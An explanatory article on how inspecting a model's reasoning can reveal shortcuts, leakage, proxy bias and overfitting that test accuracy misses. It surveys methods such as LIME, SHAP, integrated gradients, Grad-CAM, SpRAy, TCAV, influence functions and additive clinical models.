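# Detecting bias and overfitting in predictive models by inspecting their reasoning

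## What flaws can a predictive model have that its test accuracy does not show?

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past cases, that outputs a label or a risk for a new case. Doctors use these predictions to choose treatments, banks to decide on loans, and judges to decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. Developers mostly judge a model by how often it is right about cases they held back while building it. A model can do well on that measure and still rely on something nobody would accept as a reason, such as the mark of the scanner that took an X-ray, a neighbourhood that stands in for race, or a coincidence in one batch of records. The question is whether inspecting how a model reaches its predictions can reveal flaws that test accuracy does not reveal.

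### Training data, test data and the usual scores

Developers randomly split past cases with known outcomes into training data, which is the larger part, and test data, which they set aside until training is finished. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs closely match the recorded outcomes in the training data. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model then labels correctly. It depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If 5% of patients have a disease, a model that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate. Many papers therefore also report the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

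The random split produces test cases that are new to the model but otherwise resemble the training cases. The test can therefore expose a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but it misses many other flaws, because any pattern that runs through all the records before the split appears in both parts afterwards. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the layout changed. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), so no score on such pictures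 can show which rule the network learned.

### A model that reads only the hospital's mark

Suppose 500 patients come from hospital A, where 450 of them have pneumonia, and 500 come from hospital B, where 50 do. Each hospital's X-rays have a distinctive mark in the corner. A model that uses only this mark predicts "pneumonia" for everyone at A and "healthy" for everyone at B. It is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients, so its accuracy is 90%, and its AUC is 0.90. Its scores on a random fifth of the patients held back as a test set would differ only by a little sampling noise, because about 90% of the held-back patients from A and 10% of those from B would have pneumonia.

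Now a third hospital starts using the model. Its scans look like B's, and 30% of its patients have pneumonia. The model answers "healthy" every time. Its accuracy is 70%, which might pass for a disappointing but tolerable drop, and it does not find a single case. (The AUC is more informative here: every patient gets the same score, so it is exactly 0.5.)

The example simplifies a real case, retold by Geirhos and colleagues, in which a classifier detected pneumonia well in scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the image, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

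Even at a second hospital, a model's average performance may not reveal its flaws. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes work at MIT on chest X-ray models in which some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of the patients at another, while their average performance there stayed high.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

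The link between the mark and the disease is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the outcome in one dataset but has no meaningful link to it and may not hold in other data. The correlation is in the data, and a model's reliance on it is called a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction and also sorts spurious correlations by where they come from. Photographs of waterbirds mostly have water in the background because waterbirds live near water, and better sampling would not change that. It would remove a correlation that comes from how the photographs were collected, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird photographs.

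Models take shortcuts because nothing in training forbids it. The algorithm receives images and labels, with no account of what makes a waterbird a waterbird, and if the background is easier to learn than the bird, or less noisy, the background tends to win. But a spurious correlation in the data does not guarantee a shortcut in the model. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for auditing text classifiers, starts from the observation that a model may exploit only some of the spurious correlations available to it. *UNMASK* counts an attribute *a* as correlated with an outcome *y* when

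P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y).

In the hospital example, the overall rate of pneumonia is 50% and the rate given A's mark is 90%, so the mark qualifies. Anyone with the data can check that the second rate is higher, but finding out whether the model uses the mark requires examining the model.

Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 65 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that very few used this definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed to carry over to new data, because a human would not have used it, or because it could do harm. All four objections apply to the hospital token, but other correlations may meet some of these criteria and not others. Bell and Wang point out that tidal range predicts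 how bright the night is because the moon drives both. The relationship is not causal, but it is stable and can be used for prediction. Inspection can therefore establish at best which inputs a model uses, and someone who knows the task must judge whether using them is a flaw.

### Leakage, proxies and label bias

Leakage is information in the training or test data that would not be available when a real prediction is made. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) describe a model that predicted high blood pressure using inputs that included the patient's blood-pressure drugs. The drugs are on the record because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. In another case, images from the same patient appeared in both the training and test data, so the test measured how well the model handled patients whose images it had been trained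 on. Because the leak is also in the test data, it raises the test score. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and by May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

Some researchers define leakage broadly enough to include the pneumonia models, because the test set came from the wrong population. The narrower definition limits leakage to information that does not exist yet when the model makes its prediction, such as the record of drugs a patient is given after diagnosis. The hospital's mark is already on the scan at that point, so relying on it is a shortcut rather than leakage.

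A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected attribute such as race. In a segregated city, deleting the race column does not remove race from the data if the neighbourhood column stays. (Kapoor and Narayanan use "proxy" differently, for an input that stands in for the outcome, like the blood-pressure drugs.) Using a proxy can be unfair even when it predicts the outcome well at every site and in every year. Test accuracy does not measure fairness and, if anything, is higher with the proxy.

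Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded outcome that a model learns from and the outcome people care about. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, a 2023 paper on risk assessment, gives two standard examples: courts use arrest records to estimate crime, and health systems use spending records to estimate medical need. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom commit an offence. Police patrol one more heavily and arrest 150 of the 200 offenders there, but only 50 in the other. A model that learns from arrests and knows the neighbourhood will put the risk at 15% in the first and 5% in the second. Including the neighbourhood improves the model's predictions when they are tested against arrest records, but makes them worse as forecasts of crime, because the model predicts a threefold difference between two groups whose true risk is the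 same. The paper proves more generally that extra inputs can improve prediction of the recorded label while worsening prediction of the true one. Researchers seldom have the true label, so they often have to decide whether to include an input based on assumptions they cannot check.

### Three meanings of overfitting

A model overfits when it learns patterns that occur only by chance in a particular sample, so it performs worse on new cases than it appeared to. People use the word "overfitting" for three situations that need different remedies.

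Overfitting to the training sample is the textbook flaw, and an ordinary test set reveals it. In *Why Validation Matters*, Chekroud (2018) used 125 measurements from the start of treatment to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve on antipsychotic drugs. The data came from five trials with 1,511 patients in all. The models were scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy among patients who improved and among those who did not, so chance is 50%. On the patients they had learned from, the models scored between 74.6% and 100%, depending on the trial. When Chekroud trained on half of each trial's patients and tested on the other half, the models scored between 48% and 60.6%.

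Overfitting to the test set happens when developers use it more than once. Each look at the test score influences the next choice of model, and after enough looks the chosen model also fits chance patterns in the test cases. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this adaptive overfitting and says that a test set is no longer a true test set once information from it has reached the modeller. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) produced the effect from pure noise. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random variables and a label decided by coin flip, so no model could truly beat 50% accuracy. Their simulated analyst kept only variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, each time by at least one standard deviation. About one noise variable in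 twenty passes that filter by luck, or roughly 500 in total. A model that combined 500 of them scored over 63% on both sets.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image, signal and text benchmarks, and compared choosing a model's settings on a separate validation set with choosing them on the test set. Using the test set inflated the average score for all 40 combinations of model type and benchmark, by between 0.08 and 2.81 percentage points. In 35 of the 40, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the top-ranked model never changed. The two results are compatible because Fregonara and colleagues picked among 30 random settings per run, whereas Dwork's analyst used the test set to check each of 10,000 variables. A clinical dataset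 with hundreds of columns and few patients, analysed for months, probably falls between these two cases.

A model can also overfit to one site or period. Test accuracy does not show this when the test cases come from the same hospital or the same years as the training cases, even if they were never used to build the model. In *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)*, a model of drug-resistant infections had an AUC of 0.924 on held-out cases from 2020 to 2023 and 0.586 on patients from 2024. The second figure is rough, because there were only 60 patients from 2024 and the share with resistant infections had halved. Performance does not always fall this much over time. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on 2018 patients from public hospitals in Hong Kong, and even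 the model trained only on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.85.

Overfitting to the training sample is easy to mistake for learning the quirks of one trial. Chekroud's models, trained on one trial and tested on the other four, averaged between 50.5% and 54.2%, barely above chance. A later paper in *Science* by Chekroud and colleagues, *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, reported the same pattern. Each model may have learned the peculiarities of its own trial, but in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that there were too many useless inputs for too few patients. They drew training and test patients at random from the same pool of 18 trials, so that differences between trials could not explain a drop in accuracy, and added columns of random numbers to 33 sensible predictors.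 Balanced accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.53 for one type of model and from 0.58 to 0.54 for another. On that account, much of the failure is overfitting to the training sample. Chekroud's split-half figures, already close to chance within a single trial, fit this explanation rather well.

### What "reasoning" means, and two ways of examining it

A model's reasoning here means the inputs and internal steps that produce its output, without implying that the model thinks. For a points score, the reasoning is an addition that fits on a card, but for a neural network it may be millions of multiplications, which people need a separate method to summarise. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for inspecting a model's reasoning because two models can behave identically while relying on radically different mechanisms. For example, at hospitals A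 and B, a model that uses the lungs and is wrong about one patient in ten has the same accuracy as the model that uses the mark.

People can examine a model to confirm a flaw they suspect or to discover one that nobody has thought of. To check whether a model relies on the hospital's mark, for example, they cover the mark or move it to another scan and measure how much the predictions change. When they are looking for an unknown flaw, they have no list of candidates to test and often no agreed standard for what would count as a flaw. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish debugging a known fault from detecting a faulty mechanism behind outputs that look fine.

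Experiments can make shortcuts look easier to discover than they are. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for repairing image classifiers that had learned a shortcut. Most of these methods require labels showing which images contain the misleading feature, and earlier papers had usually assumed that such labels were available. Delzer and Bender ran the methods once with the true labels and once with labels obtained through SpRAy, which groups explanations of a model's predictions across many images so that a person can spot odd strategies. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex and when very few images broke the correlation between the feature and the class, as is usual with a strong shortcut.

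Finding nothing is stronger evidence when testing a specific suspicion than when searching for unknown flaws. If covering the mark leaves every prediction unchanged, that is decent evidence that the model does not depend on the mark, but it may still depend on the scanner type, the patient's position or something else. If someone looks through 100 explanations without a suspect in mind and notices nothing odd, the model may be sound, or it may have a flaw that the method cannot display or the viewer did not recognise. A positive result from an open search also needs checking, since a person who looks at enough explanations will find some pattern in them. Checking it means turning the pattern into a specific suspicion and testing that.

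## How do the methods for inspecting a model's reasoning work?

Some models, such as neural networks or votes among a thousand decision trees, are too complicated to read directly. They need a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Most of these methods explain one prediction at a time, such as why the model rated a patient as high risk. Others describe how the model treats a whole class of cases, or summarise thousands of single explanations. Almost any single explanation could reveal a shortcut that the model uses on every scan, but if it uses the shortcut on only 2% of scans, someone has to check the explanations for those scans to find it.

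### Approximating the model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which works on any model that the user can run on new inputs. To explain why a classifier put a message in a certain category, LIME goes through four steps:

1. It makes several thousand copies of the message, each with some words deleted at random.
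2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a simple linear formula, with one number per word and only a handful of words allowed, that matches the model's outputs on the copies as closely as possible.

In symbols, if f is the model and g the linear formula, LIME looks for the g that minimises

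Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over the copies z, where π(z) is the closeness weight. The numbers in g are the explanation: a large positive number means that the word pushed the model towards its answer. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same pattern, so the accuracy figure didn't reveal the problem. Explanations could also reveal leakage. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number strongly predicted the diagnosis,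 and an explanation would have listed the ID among the reasons.

No short linear formula will fit well if the model's output bends sharply even among near-copies of the case, though the user can measure the mismatch. The choice of pieces also matters. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out one patch at a time will not reveal why, because the tint is everywhere. And since LIME draws its copies at random, a second run can give somewhat different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found several such sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations and warned users not to overlook them.

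### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Suppose a risk score starts at 10 points, adds 20 for a prior offence and 10 for youth, and adds 10 more if both hold. A young person with a prior offence scores 50, which is 40 above the baseline. The last 10 points come from the combination, so an attribution needs some rule for splitting them between the two factors.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, supplies one. It adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each raises the score, and averages over every possible order:

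| Order | Prior offence adds | Youth adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prior offence first | 20 (from 10 to 30) | 20 (from 30 to 50) |
| Youth first | 30 (from 20 to 50) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

The two averages sum to the 40 points above the baseline. For n inputs, let v(S) be the model's output when it has only the inputs in the set S. The share of input i is then

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

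where the sum runs over all sets S that leave i out, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the factor with the factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs that factor is always ½, so the prior offence gets ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 20) = 25.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They proved that among attributions that are simply added together, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the shares sum to the prediction minus the baseline, a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee the first or third property.

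A missing input has an obvious meaning in the points score, but most models cannot run with an input left blank. SHAP fills in the missing input with values from other cases and averages the resulting predictions, so its baseline is the average prediction. If half the population has a prior offence and half is young, independently of each other, the average score is 27.5. The same person's score of 50 is 22.5 points above that average, and SHAP attributes 13.75 of those points to the prior offence and 8.75 to youth. The earlier attributions are also correct, but they explain how this person differs from someone with no risk factors rather than from the average.

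Computing the formula exactly is rarely practical. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets S, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast general algorithm for it. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values with Kernel SHAP, which runs LIME's regression with different weights, chosen so that the solution is the Shapley values. Later work added a version for models built from decision trees. When Kernel SHAP fills in missing inputs, it usually treats them as independent of the known ones, so it may run the model on people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with a 25-year criminal record.

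SHAP explains single predictions, though analysts often average the size of each input's contribution over many people to describe the whole model. In principle, it could reveal leakage, for instance if it attributed nearly every prediction of high blood pressure mostly to blood-pressure drugs. It could also show that a model relies on a person's neighbourhood, but someone would have to check the data to see whether neighbourhood is a proxy for race.

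### Finding the smallest change that flips the decision

A counterfactual example is a case changed just enough that the model decides differently. Delzer and Bender describe how comparing it with the original shows what the decision depended on. Suppose a court treats scores above 25 as high risk, and the young person with a prior offence scores 50. Removing only the youth points lowers the score to 30, which is still high risk, but removing only the prior offence lowers it to 20. The counterfactual is therefore the same person with no prior offence.

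The method can expose a bias directly. If changing only the recorded race or neighbourhood turns a refusal into an approval, the model used that information. But a feature that stays the same in a counterfactual may still have affected the decision. Youth accounted for 15 of the 40 points above, yet this counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Images need extra care, because changes too small to see are often enough to flip a neural network's answer. Researchers therefore usually restrict the search to realistic pictures, for example by using a second model to generate them.

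### Gradient heatmaps

The methods so far use only the model's inputs and outputs. For a neural network, developers can also calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. A single backward pass gives this rate for every pixel in an image, and colouring each pixel by its rate makes a heatmap of one prediction.

A plain gradient can be zero for an input that mattered a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the curve is flat and the gradient is 0, although the input is responsible for the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the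 actual input x, adding up gradients on the way:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. The attributions always sum to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. The baseline matters here too, because a black hospital mark would get an attribution of exactly zero against a black image.

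Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both based on axioms, but they can disagree. For example, a model might output the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, because raising the other input would not change the output. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since proved uniqueness under four new sets of axioms. Such proofs show that a method follows from its axioms, but people still have to decide whether those axioms suit the search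 for a shortcut.

Grad-CAM gives a coarser heatmap and is designed for convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids, often 14 by 14, and each grid records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the grid's values, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image.

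In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used heatmaps to inspect a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, with 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on a separate test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors and retrained the network, its accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%. The improvement is good evidence that the original network relied on gender. The heatmaps alone could not show this, because a highlighted face is compatible with a model that uses gender, age or whether the person is wearing a surgical cap.

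### Does the heatmap depend on what the model learned?

A heatmap that outlines the object in a photograph may not reflect the model's reasoning, because a simple edge detector also outlines objects without using a model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on the model.

The parameter-randomisation test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network learned, so a heatmap that reflects the learning should change. The label-randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. This network can only memorise the labels. In the experiments, it got more than 95% of its training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Its heatmaps should therefore differ from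 those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the heatmaps would not depend on the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, also failed. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its attributions were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomised, because the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging by eye could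 accept such a map from a network trained only on random labels.

A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), disputes part of this. It found that the outcome of the parameter test depends on the images. In a photograph with a single object, a trained and an untrained network may both produce a map of that object because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and both it and the plain gradient passed the modified test. The paper concludes that the tests give no reason to prefer either method over the other.

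Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to the heatmaps of a new kind of image classifier and found that they changed a great deal when the weights were random. A method should at least pass this test on a given set of images before anyone uses it to debug a model on them. But passing only shows that the heatmap depends on the weights in some way, and it could still mark the wrong pixels.

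### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), the grouping method that Delzer and Bender later used, because nobody can look carefully at 10,000 heatmaps. The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and passes it back layer by layer. At each layer, a unit's share of the score is divided among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score is spread over the pixels. SpRAy shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and clusters similar ones. It then looks for large gaps in the eigenvalues, a list of numbers from the clustering, because a large gap means that the groups are well separated. A person then inspects the groups and judges whether each one reflects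 a sensible strategy.

Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the method on the horse pictures in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The model, an older type of image classifier, recognised horses in four ways. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two relied on a source tag in the corner, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which no one had noticed. Cutting the tag out greatly lowered the model's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

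The horse tag was also visible in individual heatmaps, so a better argument for clustering comes from a neural network trained on the same collection. The researchers had looked through its heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without seeing anything wrong. SpRAy then picked out a group of aeroplane pictures in which the network relied on the padding added at the edges to make each picture square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding. However, the approach only finds strategies that recur often enough, and in similar enough places, to form a group. This fits Delzer and Bender's poor results with complex features and very rare exceptions.

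### Testing for a concept that a person defines

A developer may want to know whether a network uses gender or skin tone, which is hard to judge from pixels because neither corresponds to a fixed set of them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces a test for such concepts called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the analyst collects pictures of striped things, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random pictures. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations, which are the numbers that the units in one layer produce for each picture. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped pictures from the random ones using these numbers. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped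 side, represents the concept.

TCAV then nudges the activations of each zebra picture slightly in that direction to see whether the zebra score goes up. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it does. Even a random set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically with 500 different random sets, and discard the concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

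In two widely used image networks, the test linked "red" to fire engines and, more troublingly, "female" to aprons. Kim and colleagues also examined a network that graded diabetic eye disease on a scale from 0 to 4. For mild disease (level 1), the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2, and the network often graded mild cases as level 2.

A TCAV score describes a whole class, which is what an auditor who suspects bias usually wants. It measures how often a concept raises the model's score for that class, but not by how much, so a concept with a faint influence on every picture gets a higher TCAV score than one with a decisive influence on half of them. TCAV also tests only the concepts that somebody has thought to collect pictures of. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that the direction representing a concept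 can be inaccurate, because a classifier trained to separate two sets of pictures may pick up on other differences between them. They use a modified calculation that is less prone to this.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers now search a network's internal activations, which concept tests already use, for concepts that nobody has specified in advance. They could collect the images that activate each neuron most, but one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and several neurons may respond to the same thing. A sparse autoencoder is a way around this problem. It is a second, smaller network that converts the activations from one layer, say 1,000 numbers, into a much longer list, say 16,000, from which it must reconstruct the originals. During training, a penalty keeps nearly all the numbers in the long list at zero for any given input. Each position in the list is called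 a feature. Ideally, a feature is active for one recognisable thing, and researchers label it by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Researchers can also inspect attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one word or image patch to another. Transformers are the design behind language models and many recent image models. To test whether a head matters, researchers switch it off, or replace its output with the output it gave for a different input, and measure how the prediction changes. For example, a researcher could run a network on a scan with hospital A's mark, but replace one head's output with its output for the same scan without the mark. If the predicted risk of pneumonia falls, that head carries information about the mark.

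A heatmap over the inputs shows which part of an image influenced the model's output. A feature inside the network may also identify what the model used in that part, such as the hairstyle in a picture of a nurse. Features and directions can also represent flaws that affect the whole image. Pahde and colleagues mention the slight shifts in colour or brightness that come from different medical scanners, which are much like the sepia tint that LIME cannot explain.

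The label given to a feature can be wrong. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that is active for male doctors could represent either the profession or the gender. If it represents the profession, the model is choosing the masculine form because of a stereotype, but if it represents the gender, there may be no bias. Finding out which it represents requires examples of female doctors or of men who are not doctors. Sparse autoencoders also learn different features from different data. In one case that Lee and colleagues cite, researchers identified a feature for refusing requests in a language model's activations on chat conversations, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

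### Tracing a prediction to the training cases

An influence ranking lists the training cases that most affected a given prediction. The obvious way to make one is to delete a case, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes, but doing this for 20,000 patients means training 20,000 models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. Let L be the model's loss, a measure of its error on a case, and let ∇L be the direction in which changing the model's parameters would increase that error fastest. The influence of training case z on test case t is

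I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the model's current parameters. Roughly, a training case has a large influence if it pulls the parameters in a direction that matters for the test case and the other training cases offer little resistance. Deleting z changes the loss on t by about −I(z, t)/n, where n is the number of training cases. The theory assumes a simpler kind of model than a neural network, but on a small network that had not even finished training, the estimates correlated at 0.86 with the results of actual retraining.

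Koh and Liang tested the influence ranking on a flaw they had deliberately introduced. They had records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, each with 127 inputs, and wanted to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and 3 of those had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had, and the model then wrongly predicted a return for many children in the test data. The influence ranking for a misclassified child revealed the problem. The 4 training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next cases, and the 3 who had returned pushed the prediction towards the error. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 inputs had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

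In that example, the ranking traced a small case of overfitting to the patients responsible for it. The ranking can also help find wrong labels. When Koh and Liang flipped the labels on 10% of a set of emails, they found the flipped ones faster by checking the most influential emails first than by starting with those that had the largest errors. The method is less suited to a model that has learned a hospital's mark, because it estimates the effect of removing one case. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of removing a whole group, such as all the patients from one hospital.

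Conventions for the sign of an influence score differ. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies influence functions to text classifiers, a positive score means that removing the training example would make the model less confident in its prediction.

A ranking identifies a training image but not the part of it that mattered. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) combines the two families of methods by drawing a heatmap on the training image. The method scores each training image by how similar its gradient is to that of the test image, then calculates which pixels of the training image this similarity depends on. When one training photograph contained both a person and a dog, the heatmap highlighted whichever of them the test image showed. In the pneumonia example, such a heatmap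 could highlight the corner of particular scans from hospital A, revealing both the mark and the scans from which the model learned it.

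## What have readable models revealed in clinical risk prediction?

A readable model is simple enough that people can follow its whole calculation and inspect it without a post hoc explanation. A points score is readable, but if it adds a fixed number of points for every year of age, it cannot represent a risk that stays flat until 50 and then climbs. Researchers found some of the best-known flaws in clinical models by using a more flexible type, the generalised additive model, which has a separate curve for each input.

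### How an additive model turns inputs into a risk

The model adds up contributions:

s = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve that converts one input, such as age, into a contribution, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. The total s is the logarithm of the odds of the outcome, and 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts it into a probability. Every curve averages zero across the training patients, so a positive contribution raises the risk above the baseline and a negative one lowers it.

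A common version, the explainable boosting machine, builds the curves out of small decision trees. All the curves start flat. The algorithm takes one input, cuts its range into a few intervals, and moves the score slightly up or down in each to reduce the model's remaining error. It does the same for the next input, and keeps cycling through the inputs until more trees stop improving its predictions on held-back data. The trees for each input add up to its curve, which is made of steps and can therefore jump. The algorithm repeats the process on random resamples of the patients and averages the results, and the spread between resamples gives error bars. It also searches the remaining errors for pairs of inputs that predict better together, and keeps the few most useful pairs.

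A doctor reads the model by looking up each feature's contribution on a graph, or on a heatmap for a pair of features. The pneumonia model described below has a baseline of about −2.2 in log-odds, because about one patient in ten died. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If everything else contributes nothing, the total is −0.85 and the predicted risk of death is 30%.

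### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of the inputs. On another, the lead was about 0.02. The project still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

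The reason was a rule that a different program had learned from the data: pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The researchers did not look inside the neural networks, but inferred that they must have learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without the asthma input, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had spotted. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

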